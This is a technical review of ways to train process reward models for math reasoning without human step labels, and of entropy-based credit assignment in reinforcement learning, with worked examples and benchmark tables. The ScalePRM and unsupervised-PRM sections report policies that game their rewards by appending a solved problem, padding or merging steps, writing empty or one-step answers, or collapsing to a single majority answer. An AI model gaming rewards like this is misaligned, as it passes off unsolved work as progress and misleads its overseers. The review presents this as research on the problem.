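Most process reward models learn from human step labels or from continuations that a program checks against known answers. A developer without step labels or known answers could use the majority answer among the model's own reasoning traces, the consensus of repeated verdicts on each step, or the probabilities that a model assigns to such verdicts.

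### Continuations that reach the majority answer

A majority-vote version of Math-Shepherd would work like this:

1. A model samples several traces for a problem, and a program finds the majority answer.
2. If too few traces agree, the program drops the problem.
3. The model writes several continuations from the end of each step.
4. Each step's label is the share of its continuations that reach the majority answer.
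5. A second model learns to predict the labels.

The shop in the example has 40 apples, sells 15 and receives 12. If 11 of 16 traces end in 37, four in 13 and one in 67, agreement is 69%, so the problem passes a 60% cutoff. The program then labels one of the traces that ended in 13, using eight continuations per step.

| Step | Continuations that reach 37 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 15 = 25 remain. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
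| Then it receives 12 more, so 25 − 12 = 13. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| The answer is 13. | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The label drops at the wrong step, exactly as it would with the known answer.

Now suppose the same model reduces 15/54, and 11 of 16 traces cancel the 5s and end in 1/4. This problem also passes, with 69% agreement. In a trace that correctly divides both numbers by 3, no continuation from "15/54 = 5/18" reaches 1/4, so the correct step gets a label of 0, while the invalid cancellation gets a label close to 1. This is the reversal derived earlier, and a PRM trained on such labels could make the same reversal on other problems.

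Filtering by agreement mostly removes problems whose majority answer might change if the model sampled again. It does little about popular wrong answers such as 1/4.

A strict filter also removes useful training data. If 95% of traces agree on the correct answer, few of them contain a serious mistake, so nearly every step gets a label close to 1. *ReARTeR* (2025), which uses known answers, drops problems that every attempt solves and problems that no attempt solves. A majority-vote filter would keep many of the problems that every attempt solves, because agreement is highest on them.

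Soft labels may reduce the damage from uncertain cases. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM directly on the share of successful continuations, on the grounds that labels near 0.5 produce weaker updates. But the updates are weaker only while the PRM's prediction is also near 0.5, because they depend on the difference between prediction and label. Soft labels also wouldn't help with 15/54, where the wrong labels are close to 0 and 1.

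No published study seems to have trained a PRM in exactly this way. *AutoPSV* (2024) comes closest. It trains a verifier on problems with known outcomes, then labels steps by how much the verifier's confidence changes from one step to the next. The paper applies this method to 7,000 generated problems without answers and notes that labeling by continuations couldn't use them. A majority answer would remove that obstacle, but the paper doesn't test this.

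### How noisy the labels are even with known answers

Continuation labels contain many errors even when the correct answer is known. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, seven Qwen models wrote continuations for steps from PRM800K. Labels under the hard rule matched the human labels 61% to 67% of the time, well below the 86% that Math-Shepherd's developers found on grade-school problems. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

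A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets a bad label if every continuation fails for some other reason. To reduce the undeserved good labels, the researchers had a language model read the successful continuations and discount any that explicitly corrected the step. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, label accuracy rose from 61% to 68% or 71%, depending on which model judged them.

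PRMs trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.3 for those trained on the corrected labels. Repeatedly replacing any label that differed too much from the PRM's own score raised the average to 57.4. This repair doesn't need correct answers, so it might also help with majority-vote labels. For example, if a PRM had learned from other problems that digits don't cancel, its scores could be used to fix the labels for 15/54. But the repair could also replace correct labels with wrong ones if the model makes the same mistake on many problems.

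*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters step labels by comparing a weak model with a strong one. Each model writes eight continuations per step, and the method keeps only the steps that get the same label from both. This is meant to remove labels that are wrong because the strong model recovered from a wrong step or the weak model failed after a correct one. The researchers tested the filter on 50 problems from PRM800K with known answers.

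| Models writing the continuations | Label accuracy | Steps on which the pair agreed (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak only (Mistral-7B) | 78.2% | – |
| Strong only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.4% | – |
| These two, where they agree | 94.1% | 70% |
| Two weak models, where they agree | 82.3% | 90% |
| Two strong models, where they agree | 85.6% | 96% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Each label is either right or wrong, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right, which determines how often they agreed. Two models of similar strength make mostly the same mistakes, so filtering by their agreement removes little. Pairing a weak model with a strong one discards about 30% of the steps and most of the errors.

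The single-model accuracies are less impressive than they look because about 76% of the steps in PRM800K have a positive label. Marking every step as correct would score about as well as the weak model. Still, the filter seems to greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. A PRM trained on about 5,000 filtered examples reached 75.2% in best-of-8 selection on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for one trained on 300,000 unfiltered examples.

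The approach failed when Wang and colleagues used a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. That model recovered from mistakes so often that more than 98% of steps got a "correct" label. This is a serious problem for any continuation labels, because developers now routinely train models to check and revise their work.

The details of the filter would matter even more without known answers. If both models checked their continuations against the same wrong majority answer, they could agree on reversed labels. If each used its own majority answer, their labels would tend to conflict wherever those answers differed, and the filter would discard many of the affected steps. It would still fail to catch a mistake that both models make.

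Evidence is mixed on whether other models supply better pseudo-labels than the model being trained. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares rewards for final answers in two reinforcement learning experiments, neither of which used step labels. In the first, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the reward was agreement with the model's own majority, 4.5 points with the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points with known answers. In the second, which trained a larger model on GSM8K, the model's own majority raised MATH-500 accuracy slightly more than the other models' consensus did (9.0 points against 8.5).

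### Methods that avoid step labels but not answers

Several methods with names that suggest free supervision still need to know which final answers are correct. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step in a correct solution as right and every step in an incorrect one as wrong. Many of these labels are false, so to soften them, the PRM divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a neutral "buffer". In a correct solution, training pushes the sum of "right" and "buffer" toward 1, so the PRM can assign probability to the buffer when a step is doubtful. Training randomly leaves the buffer out of the sum some of the time, which stops the PRM from using it for every step.

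FreePRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels from the same base model averaged 28.9. The buffer probably isn't the main reason for the gap. In tests with a fifth of the data, adding the buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and giving the last step three times the weight raised it to 49.1. The extra weight makes sense because the outcome is a more accurate label for the last step than for earlier ones. Results were also erratic, since training on 40% of the data gave only 41.7.

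In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model on whole-solution outcomes in a form that also gives each step a score. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the model further, which again suggests that those labels contain little information beyond the outcome.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace continuations with answer probabilities. With one wrong answer for comparison, a step's score is

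log [p(correct answer | question, step) / p(correct answer | question)] − log [p(wrong answer | question, step) / p(wrong answer | question)]

For example, suppose a model that sees only the apple question gives the correct answer, 37, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer, 13, a probability of 0.2. When it also sees the faulty subtraction, these become 0.1 and 0.8. The score is the change in the log-probability of 37 minus the change for 13, or −1.79 − 1.39 = −3.18. The full method averages over four wrong answers. It took 84% less time than labeling by continuations and generated 98% fewer tokens, and the resulting PRM was at least as accurate. But the method requires the correct answer. If a majority vote picked 13 instead, and 37 was treated as the wrong answer, the score would be +3.18.

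Confidence can also be used to choose which steps to check. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) starts with the step where uncertainty rises most, samples continuations from there, and checks them against known answers. However, its uncertainty formula rescales the token probabilities in a step to sum to 1 and then takes the entropy. For a step of n tokens with similar probabilities, the result is close to log n, whether those probabilities are all 0.99 or all 0.3. A rise in measured uncertainty may therefore mostly reflect a longer step.

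### Voting on each step

Asking a model to check each step avoids the need for a target answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then verified each solution 16 times, judging every step as correct or incorrect. The majority verdict on each step became its label. They then picked one written verification that matched the majority on every step, and trained the 14-billion-parameter model to produce such verdicts.

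Voting over a verifier's judgments, like voting over answers, helps only where the verifier is usually right. If it catches a given mistake 70% of the time, a majority vote of 16 judgments catches it about 95% of the time, with ties split evenly. If it catches the mistake 40% of the time, the vote catches it only 21% of the time. But judging a step is a different task from solving the problem, so a model that usually cancels the 5s when it simplifies 15/54 may still recognize the rule as invalid when it judges that step alone.

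The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for PRMs trained on different labels. The smaller verifier was the same size as the model being trained.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-32B verifier | Qwen2.5-14B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One verification per solution | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Majority of 16 verdicts on each step | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | not tested |

Voting without reference answers did slightly better than verification with them. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to verifiers judging steps by the result when they know the answer. In the 16/64 solution, for example, such a verifier might accept cancelling the 6s because 1/4 is correct. But the comparison probably isn't equal, since they describe 16 verifications only for the voting methods. They also did not test a vote among verifiers that all had the reference answer, which might do better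 still.

The researchers also labeled 788 steps without seeing the synthetic labels. Majority verdicts matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and single verdicts matched on 76%. This suggests that voting improves the labels themselves. The results with the smaller verifier show that the method doesn't depend on a much stronger model. Without this training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.2 when prompted to act as a critic.

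*ConsistRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole responses. A model repeatedly judges which of two responses is better, then trains on the consensus combined with pseudo-labels from earlier rounds.

### Reinforcement learning with ScalePRM

Rahman and colleagues then used their PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict on a solution was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, for one greedy attempt and for the mean of 16 sampled attempts.

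| Reward | One greedy attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Known answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM that gives only verdicts | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM that explains each verdict | 47.4% | 45.2% |

Training with rewards from the PRM that generated explanations for its verdicts gave better results than training with known answers on all six benchmarks by both measures, so the gain probably isn't due to chance on a few small tests. In a control run with coin-flip rewards, accuracy stayed at its starting level, so training alone doesn't explain the gain either.

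However, this is only indirect evidence for step rewards, because every token in a solution received the same advantage. The PRM did examine each step before its final verdict, so it might reject the 16/64 trace.

Other experiments used the step verdicts directly in the reward. In the most successful version, a token in a good solution gets a positive advantage only if its step is correct, and a token in a bad solution gets a negative one only if its step is wrong. The cancellation in 16/64 would then get no credit even if the solution passed. This version reached 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. The evidence is tentative, because the reward based on the final verdict alone averages 45.1% on the same benchmarks in the final results.

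The policy found three ways to raise its reward without solving more problems:

- **Appending a solved problem.** When the reward had no format rules, the policy added an unrelated problem that it could solve to the end of its response. The PRM judged that problem instead. Two of the PRMs were giving nearly perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.
- **Adding steps.** One reward was 0.4 × (share of correct steps) + 0.6 × (final verdict). A failed solution with four correct steps out of five gets 0.32, but splitting the work into 20 steps, 19 of them correct, raises this to 0.38. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training.
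- **Merging steps.** Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

Format rules stopped the first exploit by requiring each response to contain exactly one answer, with nothing after it. The other two came from the formulas that combined step scores, so a more accurate PRM might not have prevented them.

A comparison run without the PRM rewarded the policy for matching the majority answer among its own 16 solutions. Accuracy followed the known-answer run at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The PRM's output doesn't depend on how many solutions agree, so the policy can't exploit it this way. But the policy can exploit a fixed PRM in other ways, as the appended problems show.

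### Scoring plus and minus marks

Gadetsky and colleagues use a verifier's probabilities instead of its written verdicts. They prompt a language model to mark each step "+" if it is correct and "−" if it is not. To test the claim that step 2 contains the first error, a program inserts "+" after step 1 and "−" after step 2, then adds up the log-probabilities the model gives those marks.

Suppose the model reads the 16/64 solution with "+" after every earlier step, and gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3.

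| Claimed first error | Marks | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | −0.62 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.11 | −2.23 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.25 | −1.38 |

Step 2 gets the best score. These probabilities are different from token confidence. A model could write "cancel" with a probability of 0.98 and still give "−" a high probability when it judges the step.

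The researchers report that the scores are more reliable when the model judges several traces together. They put about 13 marked traces into one prompt, so the earlier traces and their marks serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM starts from the same language model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) and proposes where the first error occurs in each trace. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for proposals that give the whole batch a high score. The training traces came from PRM800K, without the human labels. After training, the PRM scores each trace separately.

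Judging traces together could let the PRM get a high score by giving them all the same label. If every earlier trace has "+" after all its steps, the model continues the pattern and gives "+" a high probability whatever the next step contains. The same happens if every trace has "−" after its first step.

To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty when more than 75% of a batch, weighted slightly by trace length, falls into these two categories. In a batch of 12 traces of equal length, nine can fall into them without a penalty. The penalty could backfire on easy problems, where nearly all traces may be flawless, by encouraging the PRM to report errors that aren't there. The researchers also reward the PRM for keeping some probability on other possible error positions. They set the strength of this reward by watching the training curves, which doesn't require labels.

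The table shows the results on ProcessBench. The untrained judge is the same language model, scoring one trace at a time.

| Problems | Untrained judge, F1 | Unsupervised PRM, F1 | First error found in flawed traces | Flawless traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44% | 89% |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34% | 48% |

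The unsupervised PRM was clearly better than the judge, especially on hard problems. But it missed about two-thirds of the first errors in olympiad-level problems and wrongly reported errors in about half of the flawless solutions. The experiment can't separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training, because the judge had neither.

The judge is a weak baseline because it must give its verdict in a single symbol. The PRM averages 48.4, but Rahman and colleagues list 52.2 for the same language model when it is simply prompted to write a critique, so training didn't match what the model could already do. The PRM needs much less compute to run, though, because it reads a solution once and generates no text.

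### What best-of-8 selection can show

Gadetsky and colleagues also compared their PRM with supervised ones. They used each PRM to choose among eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem in three benchmarks. The next table shows these results and each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0% |
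| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Skywork-7B | 42.1 | 60.8% |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6% |

A supervised PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the human labels, with otherwise the same setup, scored 60.0%. Best-of-8 accuracy varies by less than a percentage point across all the PRMs in the table, including the unsupervised one, although their F1 scores range from 26.6 to 73.5. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, so a better PRM could have scored higher. The unsupervised PRM's parity with supervised ones therefore shows that this test hardly distinguishes between good and bad error detectors.

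Larger samples gave clearer gains for weak models. With 256 solutions per problem, the unsupervised PRM raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.6% to 31.7%, 6.9 points above majority voting. In this setup, the PRM also guided the generation of solutions through a tree search. For larger models, majority voting was a much stronger baseline, and the tree search lowered accuracy.

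### Slower reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the unsupervised PRM did better than its supervised counterpart. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems, using roughly the lowest step score as each solution's reward. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, over up to three runs.

| Policy | Known answers | Supervised twin | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
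| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | failed early | 48.6%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | failed early | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |

*Measured at the last checkpoint before reward hacking.

With the unsupervised PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 updates without visible reward hacking. With its supervised counterpart, the 7-billion-parameter model failed in fewer than 50 updates and the smaller model after several hundred. Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both PRMs, after about 100 updates with the unsupervised PRM and about 30 with the supervised one.

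The policy also exploited the two PRMs differently. With the supervised twin, it wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only the two possible equations and received a score of 0.99.

That score is accurate in a sense, because the step is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the solution will reach an answer, as continuation labels do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that whether a step is correct may be unrelated to whether the solution reaches an answer. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step to a correct but unfinished solution can't raise the reward, and a wrong step could lower it.

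To find out why the unsupervised PRM held up better, the researchers used it to label the PRM800K traces, then trained a new PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to give empty responses and instead put a complete solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, but this test used only one policy and doesn't show why the labels help.

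The practical advantage may be smaller than it appears in these runs. A rule that gives no reward to responses without a final answer, similar to ScalePRM's format rules, would probably have prevented both the empty and the unfinished responses.

### Why weak error detection can still give a useful reward

A PRM that finds only a third of first errors can still improve a policy, because its reward can be useful even when it flags the wrong step. If the first error is in step 3 and the PRM flags step 5, ProcessBench gives no credit. But a reward based on the lowest step score is low whichever of the two steps is flagged, so the flawed trace still gets a lower reward than better ones.

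On OlympiadBench, for example, the PRM passes 55% of flawless traces and finds the exact first error in 35% of flawed ones, which gives an F1 score of only 43%. But suppose it flags some step, right or wrong, in 80% of the flawed traces. If a trace gets a reward of 1 when the PRM flags nothing, flawless traces average 0.55 and flawed ones 0.20. As with randomly flipped rewards, the expected GRPO update then points in the same direction as with a perfect detector but is only 35% as large, before dividing by the standard deviation.

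This works only if the PRM's mistakes are spread fairly evenly. If it tends to flag long solutions or unusual notation, the policy will learn to avoid them. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, length-based errors did far more damage than random ones. Neither F1 nor best-of-8 accuracy measures this kind of bias, which may be why the supervised version of the PRM looked harmless until the policy learned to give empty responses.

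Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy does not fully predict its usefulness. Their results support this for ranking whole solutions, but are much weaker evidence that the PRM credits the right steps. A detector that flagged a random step in every flawed trace could produce the same ranking. A more direct test would keep each trace's total reward the same and compare assigning it to the steps the PRM scores highest with assigning it to random steps.

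## Reinforcement learning that concentrates credit on high-entropy tokens

Entropy can also help when final answers are known. The methods below reward a trace by checking its final answer against the known one, and use entropy only to choose which tokens receive the credit or blame. Entropy then only has to indicate where training can make a difference, not whether a step is right.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to their forking tokens, the 20% of tokens with an entropy above 0.672. They first tested whether these tokens benefit from randomness. They had the model solve AIME problems with separate sampling temperatures for forking tokens and all other tokens, varying one temperature while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked far better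 than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the second result. At a temperature of 2, the nearly certain distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), so the chance of drawing an unlikely token rises from 2% to 17%. The uncertain distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) hardly changes. A high temperature at the nearly certain tokens would therefore ruin the text even if no uncertain token were a real fork. The harm from lowering the temperature is more informative, because it suggests that random choices at uncertain positions help the model find solutions.

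### Training on a fifth of the tokens

For training, Wang and colleagues started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model and skips problems whose traces are all right or all wrong. They made one change:

masked advantage = advantage if the token's entropy is in the top 20% of the batch, otherwise 0

The cutoff is recalculated from each batch, so the 0.672 from the temperature test plays no part.

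In the apple problem from earlier, one trace subtracts the delivery of 12 apples instead of adding it. Suppose 12 of 16 traces reach the correct answer, 37. Each correct trace then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. In the ordinary update, all 32 tokens of the faulty trace get −1.73. With the mask and a batch cutoff of 0.6, only the five most uncertain tokens get −1.73: "so", "remain", "Then", another "so" and the wrong minus sign. The other 27 get 0.

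The mask therefore penalizes four harmless words as heavily as the mistake. Training can still teach the model to avoid the mistake because the advantages of the 16 traces sum to zero. If "so" is equally common in right and wrong traces, its positive and negative updates cancel out on average. The minus sign appears only in wrong traces, so its penalties add up. The evidence that the minus sign is a mistake comes from the known answers, and entropy only limits which tokens are updated. If the cutoff were 0.7, the mask would keep the four harmless words and drop the minus sign, which has an entropy of 0.67.

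A gain from this kind of training is therefore evidence that uncertain tokens are useful to train on, but not evidence about whether the steps containing them were correct.

The table compares the mask with ordinary DAPO on three Qwen3 base models. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% | Average, all tokens → top 20% | Increase in response length |
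|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 37% |
| 14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 61% |
| 32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 24% |

The gains grow with model size, though the largest, 11 points on AIME 2025, amounts to only about three problems. Reversing the mask, so that the 8B model trained on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, reduced accuracy well below that of ordinary training.

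Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. Keeping the top 20% of tokens by entropy kept overall entropy higher during training than keeping 10%, 50% or 100%. They suggest that the 8B model lacked the capacity to benefit from exploration. The exploration explanation is plausible, but the mask also made responses longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exploration from that of more reasoning.

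The evidence beyond Qwen and mathematics was thin. The 32B model, trained only on mathematics, also scored higher on LiveCodeBench with the mask. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on AIME 2024 with the mask, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on 10,000 solutions by a Qwen model. They considered this result less convincing because accuracy was low with or without the mask.

### Why so many tokens can be left out

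Ordinary training already learns little from confident tokens. When the policy draws a token with probability p, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to advantage × (1 − p). Averaged over possible draws, (1 − p) becomes 1 − Σp², which is 0.04 for the nearly certain distribution and 0.66 for the uncertain one, a 17-fold difference. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for nearly certain tokens, this effect shrinks roughly in step with entropy.

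In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on a random half of the tokens and doubled their weight, which leaves the expected update unchanged. Accuracy on mathematics problems matched that of GRPO with every token. The 8B model's match with full training is therefore weak evidence that high-entropy tokens matter more than others. The gains in the larger models and the failure of the reversed mask are better evidence.

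Lv and colleagues argue that entropy also misranks tokens from different traces, because it ignores how much reward is at stake. They rank tokens by roughly entropy × |advantage|, and score tokens at 0 if the algorithm's cap would block their updates. In the apple problem, a token with an entropy of 0.5 in a wrong trace scores 0.87, while one with an entropy of 1.2 in a correct trace scores 0.69. The score favors tokens from whichever outcome is rarer for the problem. Training on the top 20% of tokens by this score gave better results than training on the top 20% by entropy in mathematics (by about one to three points), programming and commonsense questions. *EARL* (2025) applies the focus on high-entropy tokens to Verilog, a hardware design language.

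### A replication with mixed results

In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B-Base with the mask and found that small details could turn a gain into a loss. They also tested their own method, which ranks tokens by entropy within each trace and reduces the weight smoothly. In correct traces, the weight halves with every 10% of the ranking, to a minimum of 0.1. The table shows average accuracy over the last three checkpoints.

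| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| 80/20 mask, original training script | 82.7% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| 80/20 mask, DAPO settings, cutoff across the batch | 74.1% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| 80/20 mask, DAPO settings, cutoff within each trace | 82.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| CreditFilter | 87.6% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| CreditFilter with random ranks | 84.9% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
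| CreditFilter with reversed ranks | 69.4% | 17.6% | 11.9% |

With the same settings as DAPO, the original batch-wide cutoff made the model worse, but a cutoff within each trace helped on both AIME sets. Zhao and colleagues explain that a batch-wide cutoff keeps most of a long, uncertain, wrong trace but can discard all of a confident, correct one. The batch-wide cutoff therefore changes both which tokens count and how much each trace counts.

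The random and reversed ranks are the most useful controls because they change only the ranking. Random ranks beat DAPO by one to four points, so some of the improvement does not come from entropy. The correct order added another three to eight points.

Each row is a single training run, though, and results vary a lot between runs. When the researchers repeated DAPO with three orderings of the training problems, its MATH-500 accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Over the same three orderings, CreditFilter led by 8 to 11 points on average, and its worst run beat DAPO's best on both AIME sets. CreditFilter also produced longer responses and so trained on about twice as many tokens, but it still led at equal numbers of training tokens.

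Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the choice of token affects success. A position's *forking value* is the variance, over the possible next tokens, of the chance of reaching the correct answer. In the earlier example, a plus sign led to answer A 95% of the time and a minus sign 25% of the time. If A is correct and both signs are equally likely, the forking value is 0.35², or about 0.12. The choice between "so" and "thus" has the same entropy but a forking value of 0.

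For the base model, the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy held 68% of the total forking value in correct traces and 63% in wrong ones. So the choice of token matters more, on average, where entropy is high. The researchers split forking value into the chance that two draws of the next token differ and the effect on success when they do. The effect was fairly constant across the entropy ranking, except in the top 0.25% of tokens (about two per trace), where it was six times as large as in most of the top fifth.

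The best share of tokens to keep may differ between model families. On the Qwen models, the fitted chance that two draws differ fell to between 14% and 28% of its peak by the 20% mark. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was still about 60% of its peak, so a 20% cutoff there would discard many tokens nearly as uncertain as those it keeps.

### How to treat uncertain tokens in failed traces

*EP-GRPO* (2026) argues that entropy-based weights ignore whether a token helped or hurt. Entropy has no sign, so the direction of the update has to come from the final answer. As explained earlier, entropy only sets an upper limit on how much a token can reveal about the answer on average. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for the final reward.

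They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on four subsets of tokens, split by whether the trace succeeded and whether the token's entropy was above the average for that problem's traces (uncertain) or not (confident). Within successful traces, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain tokens to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy. The resulting model also solved a smaller share of problems at least once in 32 attempts. Within failed traces, training on uncertain tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones.

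Their method, HAPO, therefore gives uncertain tokens more credit in successful traces and more blame in failed ones. Other methods also give these tokens more credit in successful traces but treat failed traces differently. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) includes one of them, GTPO, in a comparison of formulas. HICRA, the last method in the table, singles out planning phrases.

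| Method | Successful traces | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mask | Credit only at uncertain tokens | Blame only at uncertain tokens |
| HAPO | More credit at uncertain tokens | More blame at uncertain tokens |
| GTPO | More credit at uncertain tokens | More blame at confident tokens |
| HICRA | More credit for planning tokens | Less blame for planning tokens |

HAPO averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 47.9% for the 80/20 mask, 47.2% for DAPO and 43.8% for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, HAPO averaged 57.0%, and the mask (53.7%) did worse than DAPO (55.1%). At the published settings, HAPO changes each advantage by at most 10%, so a gain of three to five points over GRPO is surprisingly large. Assigning the same changes to random tokens would help show whether entropy is responsible for the gain.

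### Planning tokens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that training should target planning instead of uncertainty. To find planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach", they collected sequences of three to five words or word parts from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They count every token in these phrases as a planning token.

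Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The second figure is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems, partly because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 4% of all tokens and 60% of them had high entropy, they would be only 8% of the high-entropy group. A token outside the phrase list can also mark a real choice in the reasoning, such as the choice between plus and minus.

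HICRA raises the advantage of each planning token by 20% of its absolute value, so +1 becomes +1.2 and −1 becomes −0.8. If a phrase is equally common in right and wrong traces, its ordinary positive and negative advantages cancel out, but HICRA's bonus is positive in both cases. As a side effect, the policy learns to write more planning phrases even if they make no difference to the answer.

Compared with GRPO, HICRA raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.6% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 38.5% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose by only half a point, and accuracy fell on two of the six. HICRA also helped on most tests of reasoning about images. The researchers did not train a model with the 80/20 mask, so the results don't show that planning tokens are a better target than high-entropy ones. They did compare HICRA with an entropy bonus, which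 encourages uncertainty at every token instead of concentrating learning where uncertainty is already high. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

### What training changes

If models learn at uncertain tokens, trained models should differ from their base models mainly at those positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* tests this on four pairs of Qwen models by checking, at each position in the base model's solutions, whether the trained model prefers a different token. It did at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The preferred token was nearly always among the base model's top five.

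The paper's subtitle describes this as "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". As causal evidence, the researchers had the base model generate solutions and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but the match was guaranteed. Both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every token they disagreed on produces the trained model's own solution.

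In a second, more informative test, the researchers swapped in the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. These replacements matched the trained model's accuracy for one model pair, came close for another and recovered a substantial part of the gain for the other two. Entropy was therefore a good guide to where a correction would help, but the trained model still had to supply the replacement token.

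The researchers then built a cheaper training method, ReasonMaxxer, which learns from right and wrong traces at high-entropy positions and keeps the model close to its original behavior elsewhere. After ReasonMaxxer training on only 50 problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks, while two models that others had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. ReasonMaxxer also beat the available baselines on Mistral-7B, though the reinforcement learning baseline had not improved on the original model.

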